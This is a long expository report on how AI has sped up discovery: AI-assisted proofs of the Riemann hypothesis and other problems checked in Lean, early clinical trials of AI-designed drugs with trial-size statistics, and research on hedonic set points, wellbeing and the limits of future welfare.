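At the end of 2025, there was little evidence that AI could solve open mathematical problems. OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten problems left behind by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) reported that the model had only found and reproduced solutions online that others had overlooked. Ten days later, the company Harmonic said its system had proved another Erdős problem in six hours. The proof was correct, but Erdős had omitted a condition in two of his three papers on the problem, and without that condition the answer followed from a known result.

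Much stronger results came within months. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that a language model had settled an Erdős conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). In August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which puts the computing cost of finding all ten solutions at about $2,000. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the equations for fluid flow can break down in a finite time. That question had been open for about 90 years and is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each.

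On 6 October, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI announced a much larger set of results from an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems in the set, out of about 4,000 that the model tried. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 and solutions to special cases of another 27%. The average result took three hours of ordinary computing, which Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly to cost $100 to $1,000.

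The most famous result came on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. The hypothesis is about where a certain function equals zero. The locations of those zeros determine how closely the number of primes below a given value follows a simple formula. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of computer code and no ordinary paper.

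### Which proofs have passed a check

The code was in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel tests every step against basic axioms. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to occur in all of them.

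Lean cannot check whether the statement at the top of the file is the problem that mathematicians care about, so someone has to read the statement and compare the two. For the Riemann hypothesis, two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library checked both the statement and the proof within a day. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes their joint certificate that "both the statement and the proof" are correct. The organisations used several proof checkers, including two that have been formally proved unable to accept a false argument.

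The other results vary a good deal in how well anyone has checked them.

| Result | Announced in 2026 | State of checking when last reported |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes equations can break down | September | Lean proof exists, but doesn't match the published paper |
| 372 open problems | October | 42% have a complete Lean proof; 3 withdrawn, 14 repaired |
| Kakeya conjecture in all dimensions; disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis | October | Text released for experts to study |
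| Existence of Yang–Mills theory | October | Lean proof accepted by five physicists; a critic disputes what it proves |
| Riemann hypothesis | November | Lean proof and statement both certified |
| Navier–Stokes breakdown with no outside force | November | Paper relies on a numerical certificate not yet released |

Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found different arguments in the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs.

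The Yang–Mills case is more doubtful. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and the Clay problem asks for a proof that the theory exists in a strict mathematical sense and predicts no massless particles. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the committee that OpenAI convened accepted a proof of the first part in November, while the second remains open. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official problem specifically excludes the weak kind of existence that OpenAI proved. If he is right, the proof may be valid without settling the first part of the problem.

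The Clay Institute will also be slow to decide on the Riemann hypothesis, because its rules require publication and two years of scrutiny (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). In early December it was still undecided about the prize (Forshaw, *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, 2026). The delay is no reason to doubt the result, since the Lean certificates make the proof about as secure as a proof can be when nobody yet fully understands it.

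### How much faster mathematics became

Alpöge and Claude built the Lean proof in about six weeks, between early October and mid-November, after people had failed for 167 years. Forecasts give a better idea of how much time AI saved than comparing those two periods does, because the proof draws on number theory that people spent the last fifty years developing. Understanding AI reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof. Experienced forecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year.

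In August, Anthropic described a partial result that Claude had reached while trying to prove the hypothesis, but said it did not expect those methods to lead to a full proof. OpenAI then proved a weaker version in October. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* (2026) quotes the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating, who had never expected to see even the weaker version proved in his lifetime.

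People still did part of the work. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) reports that Alpöge chose the approach and steered towards a simpler case that he understood, and Claude then supplied key steps. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem with AI tools before OpenAI tackled it, and Buckmaster says OpenAI used the same approach. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the result massive but controversial. Some critics accuse OpenAI of using unpublished work that mathematicians had shared with its tools, but the company denies this.

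Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a rival 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI, and had shared it with colleagues months before Alpöge's announcement. Mathematicians are still checking it. If it is correct, AI brought the answer forward by only a little, though it would still have produced a checked proof much sooner than people could read the draft.

The best evidence that intelligence was scarce comes from Yang–Mills theory. OpenAI's proof extends a programme that Tadeusz Balaban began in the 1980s, which had no obvious flaw but was extremely complicated. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". Amodei says almost the same about CRISPR, but Witten knows the problem and has no AI company to promote.

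Witten also thinks the second half of the problem is a long way off, since there is no earlier work like Balaban's to build on. OpenAI's model failed on about nine in ten of the problems it tried in the October release. So even in a field with no experiments, a great deal more intelligence has not removed every limit on knowledge. But the model spent only hours on most of these problems, and later models may do better.

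So far, these proofs have done little for anyone's welfare. Witten doubts that the Yang–Mills result will change how physicists work, and most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis. Medicine is a better guide to what faster discovery would do for people's lives.

### The first AI-discovered drugs in patients

The best trial so far of an AI-discovered drug tested a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target, an enzyme called TNIK, and to design the molecule, rentosertib. *Nature Medicine* published the results in June 2025.

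Researchers randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew who got what. The main aim was to test safety, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the 18 patients who took 60 milligrams once a day, and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the 17 who took the placebo.

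A gain of 118 millilitres over placebo would be impressive in a disease that normally only gets worse, but the groups were very small. Given the published margins of error, the true difference could be anything from a loss of about 10 millilitres to a gain of about 250. The result justifies a larger trial, but it is not yet good evidence that the drug works.

Such results do not always hold up. Another company, Recursion, used AI to find a new use for a compound, REC-994, in a disease of blood vessels in the brain. Early scans looked encouraging, but the company dropped the drug in May 2025 after longer follow-up failed to confirm the trend.

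A drug further along in development has done better. In December 2025 Takeda announced that zasocitinib, a pill for psoriasis, had succeeded in two large phase 3 trials, the last stage before approval. Its designers used physical simulation and machine learning to find the molecule. They already had the target, a protein called TYK2, because geneticists had linked it to psoriasis.

Madura Jayatunga and colleagues reviewed how AI-discovered molecules had fared in clinical trials up to the end of 2023. Of the 24 that had completed phase 1, which mainly tests safety, 21 (88%) succeeded, against a historical average of 40–65%. In phase 2, which tests whether a drug helps patients, 4 of 10 succeeded, about the same rate as for other drugs. With so few molecules, the true phase 2 rate could be anywhere from 12% to 74%.

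If these rates are real, AI has become good at designing safe molecules that behave well in the body, but it is no better than people at identifying which targets matter in a disease. Jayatunga and colleagues estimated that a molecule's chance of getting from phase 1 to approval could roughly double, from 5–10% to 9–18%. Fewer failures would make drugs cheaper to develop, but each successful drug would still need to go through every trial.

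Insilico says it went from choosing a target to a candidate molecule in about 18 months, and to the first human trial in about 30. The whole process from target to approval typically takes 10 to 15 years, and by the end of 2025 no regulator had approved a drug discovered by AI. If a drug normally takes twelve years, five of them before the first human trial, halving those five years would make the whole process 1.3 times as fast, and eliminating them would make it 1.7 times as fast.

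### The enzyme that Claude helped to find

A newer example comes from basic biology, where Anthropic says Claude helped discover a novel enzyme system (Reuters, September 2026). A group in Copenhagen told *The New York Times* that it had already studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude.

The dispute about credit also affects how much the example shows about speed. On the Copenhagen group's account, Claude started from the results of years of human work. It may still have found something the group had missed, which would be valuable, but that would not show that AI can do four years of biology in a few weeks, any more than AlphaFold's success shows that nobody needed to measure proteins.

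### Why a strong drug needs fewer patients

Amodei thinks clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. Statisticians can calculate how much a stronger drug would help. To compare the average result in two equal groups, a trial needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 16 / d²

patients in each group. Here *d* is the standardised effect, which is the drug's average benefit divided by the standard deviation of results among patients. The 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real benefit. A drug five times as strong needs only a twenty-fifth as many patients.

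The difference Insilico reported corresponds to an effect size (*d*) of roughly 0.6. Detecting an effect that large reliably would take about 44 patients in each group. The trial had 17 or 18 in each, which is why its result is so uncertain.

Suppose that hospitals can recruit 20 patients a month, and that a trial ends when the last patient has completed follow-up.

| Standardised effect | Patients in each group | Months to recruit both groups | Total with 3 months' follow-up | Total with 10 years' follow-up |
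|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 400 | 40 | 43 months | 160 months |
| 0.5 | 64 | 6 | 9 months | 126 months |
| 1.0 | 16 | 2 | 5 months | 122 months |

For a disease that responds within three months, the strong drug's trial finishes about nine times as fast as the weak drug's. Amodei is right about such cases, which include many infections and some cancers. When the outcome takes ten years to appear, the strong drug's trial finishes only 1.3 times as fast, because almost all of the remaining time is follow-up.

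Prevention takes longer to test than treatment, even when the product works well. Pfizer and BioNTech's COVID vaccine prevented roughly 95% of cases, but the companies tested it on about 43,000 people because most people, vaccinated or not, would not catch the disease within a few months. The researchers had to wait for 170 people to fall ill, of whom only 8 had received the vaccine. They got their answer quickly because a pandemic was under way.

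Detecting rare side effects also requires large trials. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 1,000, researchers need about 3,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. A trial with 32 patients could show that a drug works and still miss a danger that would matter once millions of people took it.

Researchers can sometimes shorten the wait by choosing people who are already close to the outcome. At the death rates used earlier to illustrate Gompertz's law, an 80-year-old has about a 3.8% chance of dying within a year. If a drug halved that risk, researchers testing it on 80-year-olds, with 2,000 people in each group, would expect 76 deaths on placebo and 38 on the drug in the first year, which would be convincing. The trial could not show whether someone who started the drug at 40 would live to 150. And if a dementia treatment works only when people take it decades before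 symptoms, a trial in 80-year-olds would wrongly suggest that it doesn't work.

### Biomarkers and simulated cells

A biomarker is something doctors can measure in the body, such as blood pressure. If a drug's effect on a biomarker reliably predicts its effect on patients' health, a trial can measure the biomarker and finish years earlier. This has worked very well for HIV, where researchers can measure the amount of virus in the blood within months instead of waiting for patients to develop AIDS or die.

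A drug that improves a biomarker may not help patients, even if people with a worse reading tend to die sooner, because the drug can harm them in some other way. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with many such beats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs did suppress these beats, but when a trial compared two of the drugs with a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, against 26 of 743 on the placebo.

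To validate a biomarker, researchers need trials that measure both the biomarker and the final outcome, preferably with several kinds of treatment. For ageing this could take decades, so the biomarker might be validated too late to be much help in testing the first treatments. AI could save some of that time by analysing stored blood samples from old trials with known outcomes. This would work only if those trials included treatments that changed the outcome, and for ageing hardly any did.

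Simulated cells would help at an earlier stage. If a computer model could predict how a patient's cells respond to a drug, researchers could discard bad candidates before testing them on anyone. Suppose each phase 2 trial takes two years and researchers run them one after another until one succeeds. If discarding bad candidates raised the success rate from 40% to 80%, the average number of trials needed would fall from 2.5 to 1.25, and the average search would take two and a half years instead of five, even though each trial would still take two years.

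Such models still needed much improvement in 2025. Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested how well several deep-learning models predict cells' responses when scientists alter their genes, and none beat very simple baselines. Better models may well follow, but they will have to learn from measurements of real cells. A model of a cell also leaves out much of what happens in a body, such as how the liver breaks down a drug.

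### Comparing mathematics with medicine

The two fields differ partly in the consequences of being wrong. An AI system can propose thousands of bad proofs, and Lean will reject them using only some electricity. A bad drug may take up years of work and expose patients to harm before anyone finds out. Making many attempts therefore works better in mathematics than in medicine, where it matters more to be right the first time. This supports Amodei's view that intelligence is worth most where other inputs are plentiful. It also supports the economists who expect progress to depend on whatever remains slow, since AI has sped up the design of drugs much more than their testing.

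But the comparison puts AI in medicine at a disadvantage, because the drugs now in trials came from much older systems. Insilico chose its target in 2019, when no language model could do serious mathematics. Even if the systems that proved theorems in 2026 are also better at choosing targets, the first evidence from patients may not arrive until about 2030. The phase 2 success rate of 40% is therefore a poor guide to what current AI can do in biology, and an even worse guide to what superintelligence could do.

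Success in mathematics may not carry over to other fields either. Developers can train a system on problems whose answers a computer can check automatically, but biology has few such problems. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. A superintelligence would by definition not have that weakness, but nobody knows whether the methods that solved the Riemann hypothesis will lead to one.

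Experts were far too pessimistic about AI in mathematics, and it is reasonable to allow for a similar surprise in choosing drug targets, designing molecules and interpreting experiments, because these tasks are mostly thinking. But avoiding a ten-year follow-up would require finding a measurement that can replace it and showing that the measurement can be trusted.

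## How much better human experience could become

Medicine could cure every disease and still leave people bored, anxious or sad, because how good a healthy life feels depends on the brain as well as on events. Psychologists have long suspected that people have a hedonic set point, a level of mood to which they tend to return after good or bad events. If nobody could change that level, better circumstances would make people feel better only for a while.

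### Lottery winners and people with disabilities

The best-known evidence for adaptation is *Lottery winners and accident victims* (1978), in which the psychologists Philip Brickman, Dan Coates and Ronnie Janoff-Bulman compared 22 winners of large prizes with 22 controls and 29 people paralysed in accidents. On a scale from 0 to 5, the winners rated their present happiness at 4.0, the controls at 3.8 and the accident victims at 3.0.

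The accident victims were clearly less happy than the controls, although the study became famous as proof that people get used to anything. The study was also too small to rule out much. By the formula for the size of a clinical trial, a study with groups of 22 can reliably detect only differences of about 0.85 standard deviations or more. Nobody had measured the same people's happiness before the win or the accident.

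A much better study came four decades later. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020), in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, used 3,362 survey responses from Swedish lottery players, collected 5 to 22 years after the draw. They compared players who had the same chance of each prize but won different amounts, so only luck separated them. An extra $100,000 raised life satisfaction, which is how people judge their lives overall, by 0.037 standard deviations, with no sign that the effect faded. The effect on happiness was smaller and too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

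People don't fully adapt to disability either. Using surveys that questioned the same people in Germany and Britain year after year, the psychologist Richard Lucas found that becoming disabled lowered life satisfaction by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations, and that people recovered little of the loss over the following years. *Does Happiness Adapt?* (Oswald and Powdthavee, 2007) estimated a larger recovery, of about 30% to 50% of the loss. Even on that estimate, someone who loses a full standard deviation remains at least half a standard deviation worse off. At the Swedish rate, raising life satisfaction by that much would take a prize of about $1.4 million.

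Marriage fits the theory of adaptation better. The Association for Psychological Science's *Life's Ups and Downs May Stick* reports that people on average return to their earlier level within a couple of years of the wedding, though it also quotes Lucas's conclusion that "adaptation is not inevitable". The average also hides differences between couples. A textbook chapter critical of the theory (Replication Index, 2026) argues that it can't explain couples who stay happy together for fifty years.

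### How much of the set point is genetic

Researchers estimate the influence of genes by comparing identical twins with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If *r* is the correlation between the wellbeing of one twin and the other, then

heritability = 2 × (r for identical twins − r for fraternal twins)

Røysamb, Moffitt and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide Well-Being*, take 0.38 as the typical correlation in wellbeing between identical twins and 0.19 as that between fraternal twins, so genes account for about 38% of the differences in wellbeing within a country.

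The genetic share is larger for the part of wellbeing that stays stable over the years. Lykken and Tellegen (1996), in *Happiness is a Stochastic Phenomenon*, tested several thousand middle-aged twins and retested smaller groups up to ten years later. People's own scores at the two times correlated at about 0.50. The correlation between one identical twin's score and the other twin's later score was 0.40, or 80% as high, which suggested that genes explain about 80% of the stable part. *Swedish Well-Being* gives a lower range of 60–70%. Income, education and marriage each explained no more than about 3% of the differences in wellbeing among Lykken and Tellegen's twins.

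Everyone's wellbeing could rise even if wellbeing is highly heritable. Height is more heritable, yet South Korean women became about 20 centimetres taller in a century. Most twin studies also compare people within one country, so they miss differences between countries, whose average ratings of life on a scale of 0 to 10 range from about 2.4 in Afghanistan to 7.8 in Finland. When Røysamb and colleagues simulated a worldwide twin study that included such differences, the correlations rose to 0.50 for identical twins and 0.34 for fraternal twins. Heritability fell to 32%, and conditions that twins share, such as living in the same country, explained another 18% of the variation. Genes may largely determine who is cheerful among people in similar circumstances, but we can infer little from that about how cheerful people could become in new circumstances or with altered brains.

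### Wanting, liking and tolerance

Drugs can lift mood within minutes, but the effect usually shrinks with repeated use. According to the opponent-process theory, this happens because the brain counters a drug's pleasant effect with an unpleasant one that restores the balance. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes and partly disputes this theory. For example, if a drug adds 10 points to someone's mood and the counter-reaction at first takes away 2, the user feels 8 points better than before, then 2 points worse than before once the drug wears off. If repeated use strengthens the counter-reaction to 9 points, the same dose makes the user feel only 1 point better, then 9 points worse.

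Robinson and Berridge accept that this happens but doubt that it explains addiction, because people often relapse months after the distress of withdrawal ends. They distinguish wanting a reward from liking it. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain areas never sought food, yet they still licked their lips when researchers put sugar solution in their mouths. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who also lack dopamine, rate chocolate milkshakes as highly as other people do. Raising dopamine makes rats work harder for food without making them like it more. In vulnerable people, repeated drug use makes the dopamine system react more strongly to reminders of the drug, so their desire for the drug grows while their enjoyment of it stays the same or falls.

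Liking depends on a much smaller brain system than wanting does. According to *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, only a fragile network of "hedonic hotspots" can intensify the pleasure of a taste, which may be why intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires. Improving human experience would therefore require acting on liking in a way that the brain didn't counteract. Stimulating the dopamine system alone might make people chase rewards all day without enjoying them any more than we do.

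### Jo Cameron

At least one person seems to have lived her whole life with little pain or anxiety. Jo Cameron, a retired teacher in Scotland, needed nothing stronger than paracetamol at 66 after a hand operation that normally causes a great deal of pain. *Microdeletion in a FAAH pseudogene identified in a patient with high anandamide* (Habib, Okorokov and colleagues, 2019) describes her case without naming her. She scored zero on standard questionnaires for anxiety and depression, and said she hadn't panicked even in a recent car accident.

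Cameron has a common genetic variant that weakens FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a molecule that acts on the same receptors as cannabis. She also has a rare deletion of DNA near the FAAH gene. Her blood contained 70% more anandamide than that of four controls, and about three times as much of two related molecules. Her son has the deletion without the common variant, and he is only partly insensitive to pain. *Molecular basis of FAAH-OUT-associated human pain insensitivity* (Mikaeili, Habib and colleagues, 2023) later traced how the deleted DNA normally helps to keep the FAAH gene active.

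She is only one person, and doctors noticed her because her operations were painless, so her cheerfulness could be partly a coincidence. Her score of zero for depression shows that she lacks low moods, not that she feels unusual pleasure. Still, if the variants are responsible, their effect has lasted for decades without the tolerance that makes most drugs less effective. This may be because her brain developed with a different chemical balance and never had a drug to counteract.

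Chemists have tried to copy the effect with drugs that block FAAH. One failed to relieve knee arthritis pain. Another caused serious brain injuries in a French trial in 2016 and killed a volunteer, probably because it also blocked other enzymes.

### Electrodes that change mood

Surgeons treat Parkinson's disease and some psychiatric disorders by placing electrodes deep in the brain, and the current sometimes lifts a patient's mood at once. *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a 73-year-old man whose mood rose as the current reached a particular part of the target area. His doctors treated this as a side effect. These reactions are uncommon. *A Neuroanatomy of Positive Affect Display* cites a series of operations on the thalamus in which stimulation made 9% of patients smile and 4% laugh. A patient may also laugh without feeling pleasure. *Deep brain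 stimulation programming for intractable obsessive–compulsive disorder* notes that about two-thirds of the contacts on an electrode have no noticeable effect on mood.

Two case reports come closer to the top of the range. In 2013 Fabienne Picard and colleagues stimulated the anterior insula of a young woman with epilepsy and reproduced the bliss she felt at the start of her seizures. In 2012 Matthis Synofzik and colleagues described a German patient who felt better and better as they raised the voltage, until he said he felt unrealistically good and it was almost too much.

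Neither case shows that such a state can last. In the largest controlled trial of deep brain stimulation for depression, which had 90 patients, 20% of patients with the current on had improved substantially after six months, compared with 17% of those with it off. Smaller studies that stimulated other parts of the brain had better results, but many had no control group.

### Psychedelics and deep meditation

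In 2006 Roland Griffiths and colleagues gave psilocybin, the active substance in magic mushrooms, to 36 healthy volunteers who had never taken such a drug. As a control, the volunteers took the stimulant methylphenidate in another session, and nobody present knew which drug was being used in either session. Two months later, about two-thirds rated the psilocybin session among the five most meaningful experiences of their lives. About a third had felt strong fear during it. All the volunteers already took part in religious or spiritual activities, so other people might react differently.

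Lasting relief from depression is harder to achieve. In a 2022 trial of psilocybin with 233 patients whom other treatments had failed to help, symptoms improved by at least half after three weeks in 37% of those given a single dose of 25 milligrams and 18% of those given 1 milligram. After twelve weeks, only 20% and 10%, respectively, were still that much better. Patients can usually tell whether they have had a strong psychedelic, which may exaggerate its benefit. Taking psilocybin more often wouldn't prolong the peak, because people become tolerant to it within days.

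Some experienced meditators say they can enter states of intense joy, called jhanas, at will and without developing tolerance. Michael Hagerty and colleagues scanned the brain of one man with 17 years of practice and found activity in reward areas during these states. A later team scanned another meditator 27 times and compared the jhanas with ordinary mental tasks. Both studies had a single subject, so they can't show whether many people could learn the skill. The evidence for ordinary meditation courses is much stronger, but their effects are much smaller. A 2014 review of 47 trials with 3,515 participants found that mindfulness programmes reduced anxiety by about 0.38 standard deviations.

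### What Pearce and Amodei propose

Amodei hopes that people could feel inspired or at peace more often. He takes the rare moments when they already do as a sign that the range of possible experience is very broad. His hope is modest, since it requires only feelings that people have had before. Someone who has one such hour a month spends about 0.2% of their waking life that way, and one hour a day would raise this to about 6%. The cases above support Amodei on what the brain can do briefly, but there is hardly any evidence on whether it can do so for much of every day.

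The British philosopher David Pearce wants to abolish suffering. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, Pearce (2012) expects parents to choose genes that give their children higher set points, and adults later to edit their own genes with the help of AI. He thinks this could make unpleasant experience "physically impossible", because the body would lack the molecular machinery for it. He expects the gains from choosing children's genes to accumulate over hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, and the gains from editing adults' genes to come sooner.

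Choosing embryos would achieve little with present knowledge. Røysamb and colleagues report that the gene variants identified so far explain only 1–2% of the differences in wellbeing. About half of genetic variation occurs between siblings, and the best of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If parents picked the most promising of ten embryos, the expected gain would be at most about

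1.54 × √(0.02 / 2) ≈ 0.15 standard deviations

If scientists knew every relevant genetic variant, the 0.02 would become 0.38 and the gain would rise to about 0.67. Making people much happier than today's happiest would probably require editing in variants that no parent carries.

Such edits could have unexpected effects. Pearce's example is a gene that made mice learn faster but also made them more sensitive to pain. He suggests offsetting this with a change to SCN9A, a gene involved in feeling pain, but accepts that the interactions would soon become hard to predict. He also doubts that anyone could run proper trials of genetic enhancement, partly because they would take decades and partly because no two people have the same genes. The second reason is weak, since drug trials balance genetic differences between groups by assigning people at random. The delay is a serious problem, and it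 wouldn't be shortened by people experimenting on themselves, as Pearce expects many to do.

### Whether people need pain and low moods

Pain protects the body. Cameron often smelled her own flesh burning before she noticed an injury, and her hip joint wore out without hurting. Some people born without a working SCN9A gene feel no pain at all, and a boy in Pakistan with this condition died after jumping off a roof. Low mood may also be useful if it makes people give up hopeless projects or leave a bad marriage.

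Pearce has often replied that people could be guided by differences between good and better feelings. Someone choosing between two options needs to know which feels better, and adding the same amount of pleasure to both doesn't change the answer. Suppose mood today runs from −10 to +10 and people can distinguish steps of one point.

| Range of mood | Smallest noticeable step | Distinguishable levels |
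|---|---|---|
| −10 to +10 | 1 | 21 |
| +10 to +30 | 1 | 21 |
| 0 to +10 | 1 | 11 |
| 0 to +10 | 0.5 | 21 |

If scientists removed everything below zero and left the maximum where it was, people would lose nearly half the levels. Pearce's reply therefore requires either a higher maximum or the ability to feel finer differences. Pearce also has to explain urgency, because a dip from bliss to contentment might not make people drop what they are doing, as a burn does. Reflexes or artificial sensors, such as the film Bostrom imagines, could protect the skin, but it is harder to see what would replace fear for a missing child.

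The worry that constant pleasure would make people idle is weaker. Motivation depends heavily on wanting, which the brain produces separately from liking, so a person could in principle enjoy everything and still be eager to act. Cameron, for example, has worked and raised two children. Her case is weaker evidence about attachment. People who love someone expect to grieve for them, and if their grief never fell below contentment, they might feel disloyal. Pearce could answer that they would still feel the loss as a large drop in happiness and would go to great lengths to prevent it.

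Pleasure may also be only part of welfare. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked whether people would plug into a machine that gave them any experiences they liked. He expected most to refuse because they want to do things, not just feel as if they were. Felipe De Brigard later asked students to imagine they were already in such a machine, and roughly half chose to stay, so part of the reluctance seems to be a preference for the life one already has. Nozick's objection also applies less to a higher set point than to the machine, because people with a higher set point could keep their real friends and work.

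### Measuring how intense a feeling is

Someone who rates an experience 10 out of 10 may mean only that it was the best so far, so ratings can't show how much better another experience could be. In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed counting pleasure in the smallest increments a person can notice. That would give a unit, but nobody knows whether one person's increments are as large as another's, or whether an increment near the top feels as big as one near the bottom.

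Another method infers intensity from trade-offs. If a person is indifferent between one minute of ecstasy and twenty minutes of mild contentment, the ecstasy is twenty times as intense, provided that value equals intensity multiplied by time. People's choices often break that rule. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, 32 students held a hand in painfully cold water twice, once for 60 seconds and once for 90 seconds, with the water warming slightly over the last 30. 69% chose to repeat the longer version, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more.

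Brain scans don't solve the problem, because researchers have to calibrate them against people's reports. Even a scanner that predicted ratings perfectly up to 10 would give no reliable figure for a state nobody has been in.

### Whether felt experience has a ceiling

No known law of physics sets a maximum intensity of pleasure. A brain of a given size and energy supply has a finite number of distinguishable states, so if feelings depend only on the state of the brain, some state must feel at least as good as every other. Each brain would then have a ceiling, but we can't tell from this how high it is or whether a larger brain would have a higher one. More neural activity doesn't always mean more feeling, since in a major seizure vast numbers of neurons fire together and the person is unconscious. Greater intelligence may not make feelings more intense either. Pearce points out that agony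 and panic, among the most intense experiences we have, are very old in evolutionary terms, while abstract thought hardly feels like anything.

To calculate the ceiling, scientists would need a theory of which physical processes produce feelings and what makes one feeling stronger or more pleasant than another. They disagree about the first part. According to global workspace theory, people become conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it widely, while integrated information theory equates consciousness with the way a system's parts form a unified whole. In 2025 researchers published an experiment with 256 people that tested both theories, and found results that conflicted with each. Neither theory includes an accepted formula for pleasure. Nobody can predict whether doubling the number of cells in someone's hedonic hotspots would double the person's pleasure or leave it unchanged,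 and nobody can yet tell whether a digital mind would feel any pleasure.

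## How good the best possible future could be

With a complete theory of pleasure, we would know how good one moment of one life could be. The value of a whole future also depends on how long lives last and how many there are, so it has three limits: the most welfare that one life could contain, the most that everyone alive at one time could have, and the most that all lives could contain across history.

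### One life, one population and all of history

If welfare adds up over time, the total for one life is its average quality multiplied by its length. If medicine kept the yearly risk of death at 1 in 2,000, the expected age at death would rise from 83 to about 2,030. If each year were also twice as good, the life would contain about 49 times as much welfare. Such a person would not need to use energy any faster than people do now, so the limit on welfare in one life depends mainly on biology and on what minds can feel. Multiplying may exaggerate the gain, because people could find later centuries less interesting than the first. They might also remember so little of their youth that philosophers would disagree about whether it was still the same life.

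The ceiling for a population also depends on energy and space. A hundred billion people using 10 kilowatts each would need 1,000 terawatts. By Murphy's figures, solar panels on a seventh of the world's land could supply that. The Sun's whole output, about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, would be enough for nearly 4 × 10²² people at that rate, if someone built them places to live.

Philosophers disagree about whether a larger population makes a future better. One future might have ten billion people with a welfare of 10 each, and another a hundred billion with a welfare of 2 each. On the total view, which adds up everyone's welfare, the larger population is better, by 200 billion to 100 billion. On a critical-level view, a life adds value only to the extent that its welfare exceeds some threshold. If the threshold is 1.5, the smaller population is better, by 85 billion to 50 billion. Other philosophers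 hold that creating a happy person benefits nobody, since someone who never exists misses nothing. For them, the ceiling for one life matters much more than the other two ceilings.

The limit on total welfare across all of history also depends on how long history lasts. Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years. If ten billion people were alive at any time during that period, and each lived for a century, there would be about 10¹⁷ lives. History could last much longer around other stars, because the smallest shine for trillions of years. It probably couldn't last for ever, though. *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, a paper on the far future of civilisation, concludes that eternal life for material beings is implausible in any universe.

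### The lives a supercluster could support

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimated how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours. He made one estimate for digital minds (people running as computer programs) and a more cautious one for biological humans.

| Step | Digital minds | Biological humans |
|---|---|---|
| Stars in the supercluster | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
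| What one star supports | 10⁴² operations per second | 10¹⁰ people |
| What one mind needs | 10¹⁷ operations per second | – |
| Minds alive at once | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Lives per century, if each lasts a century | 10³⁸ | 10²³ |
| Lives per second | about 3 × 10²⁸ | about 3 × 10¹³ |

Bostrom rounds the last row up to 10²⁹ and 10¹⁴. The figure for digital minds comes from multiplying the number of stars by the computing power around each and dividing by the needs of one mind:

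10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

The computing power is well within physical limits. For a star like the Sun, it would require about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, or some 300 times the efficiency of current chips. Landauer's limit would allow about ten thousand times more than that, although most stars are much dimmer than the Sun and would need more efficient computers, which uses up part of the margin. The main practical obstacle is building solar collectors and computers around trillions of stars.

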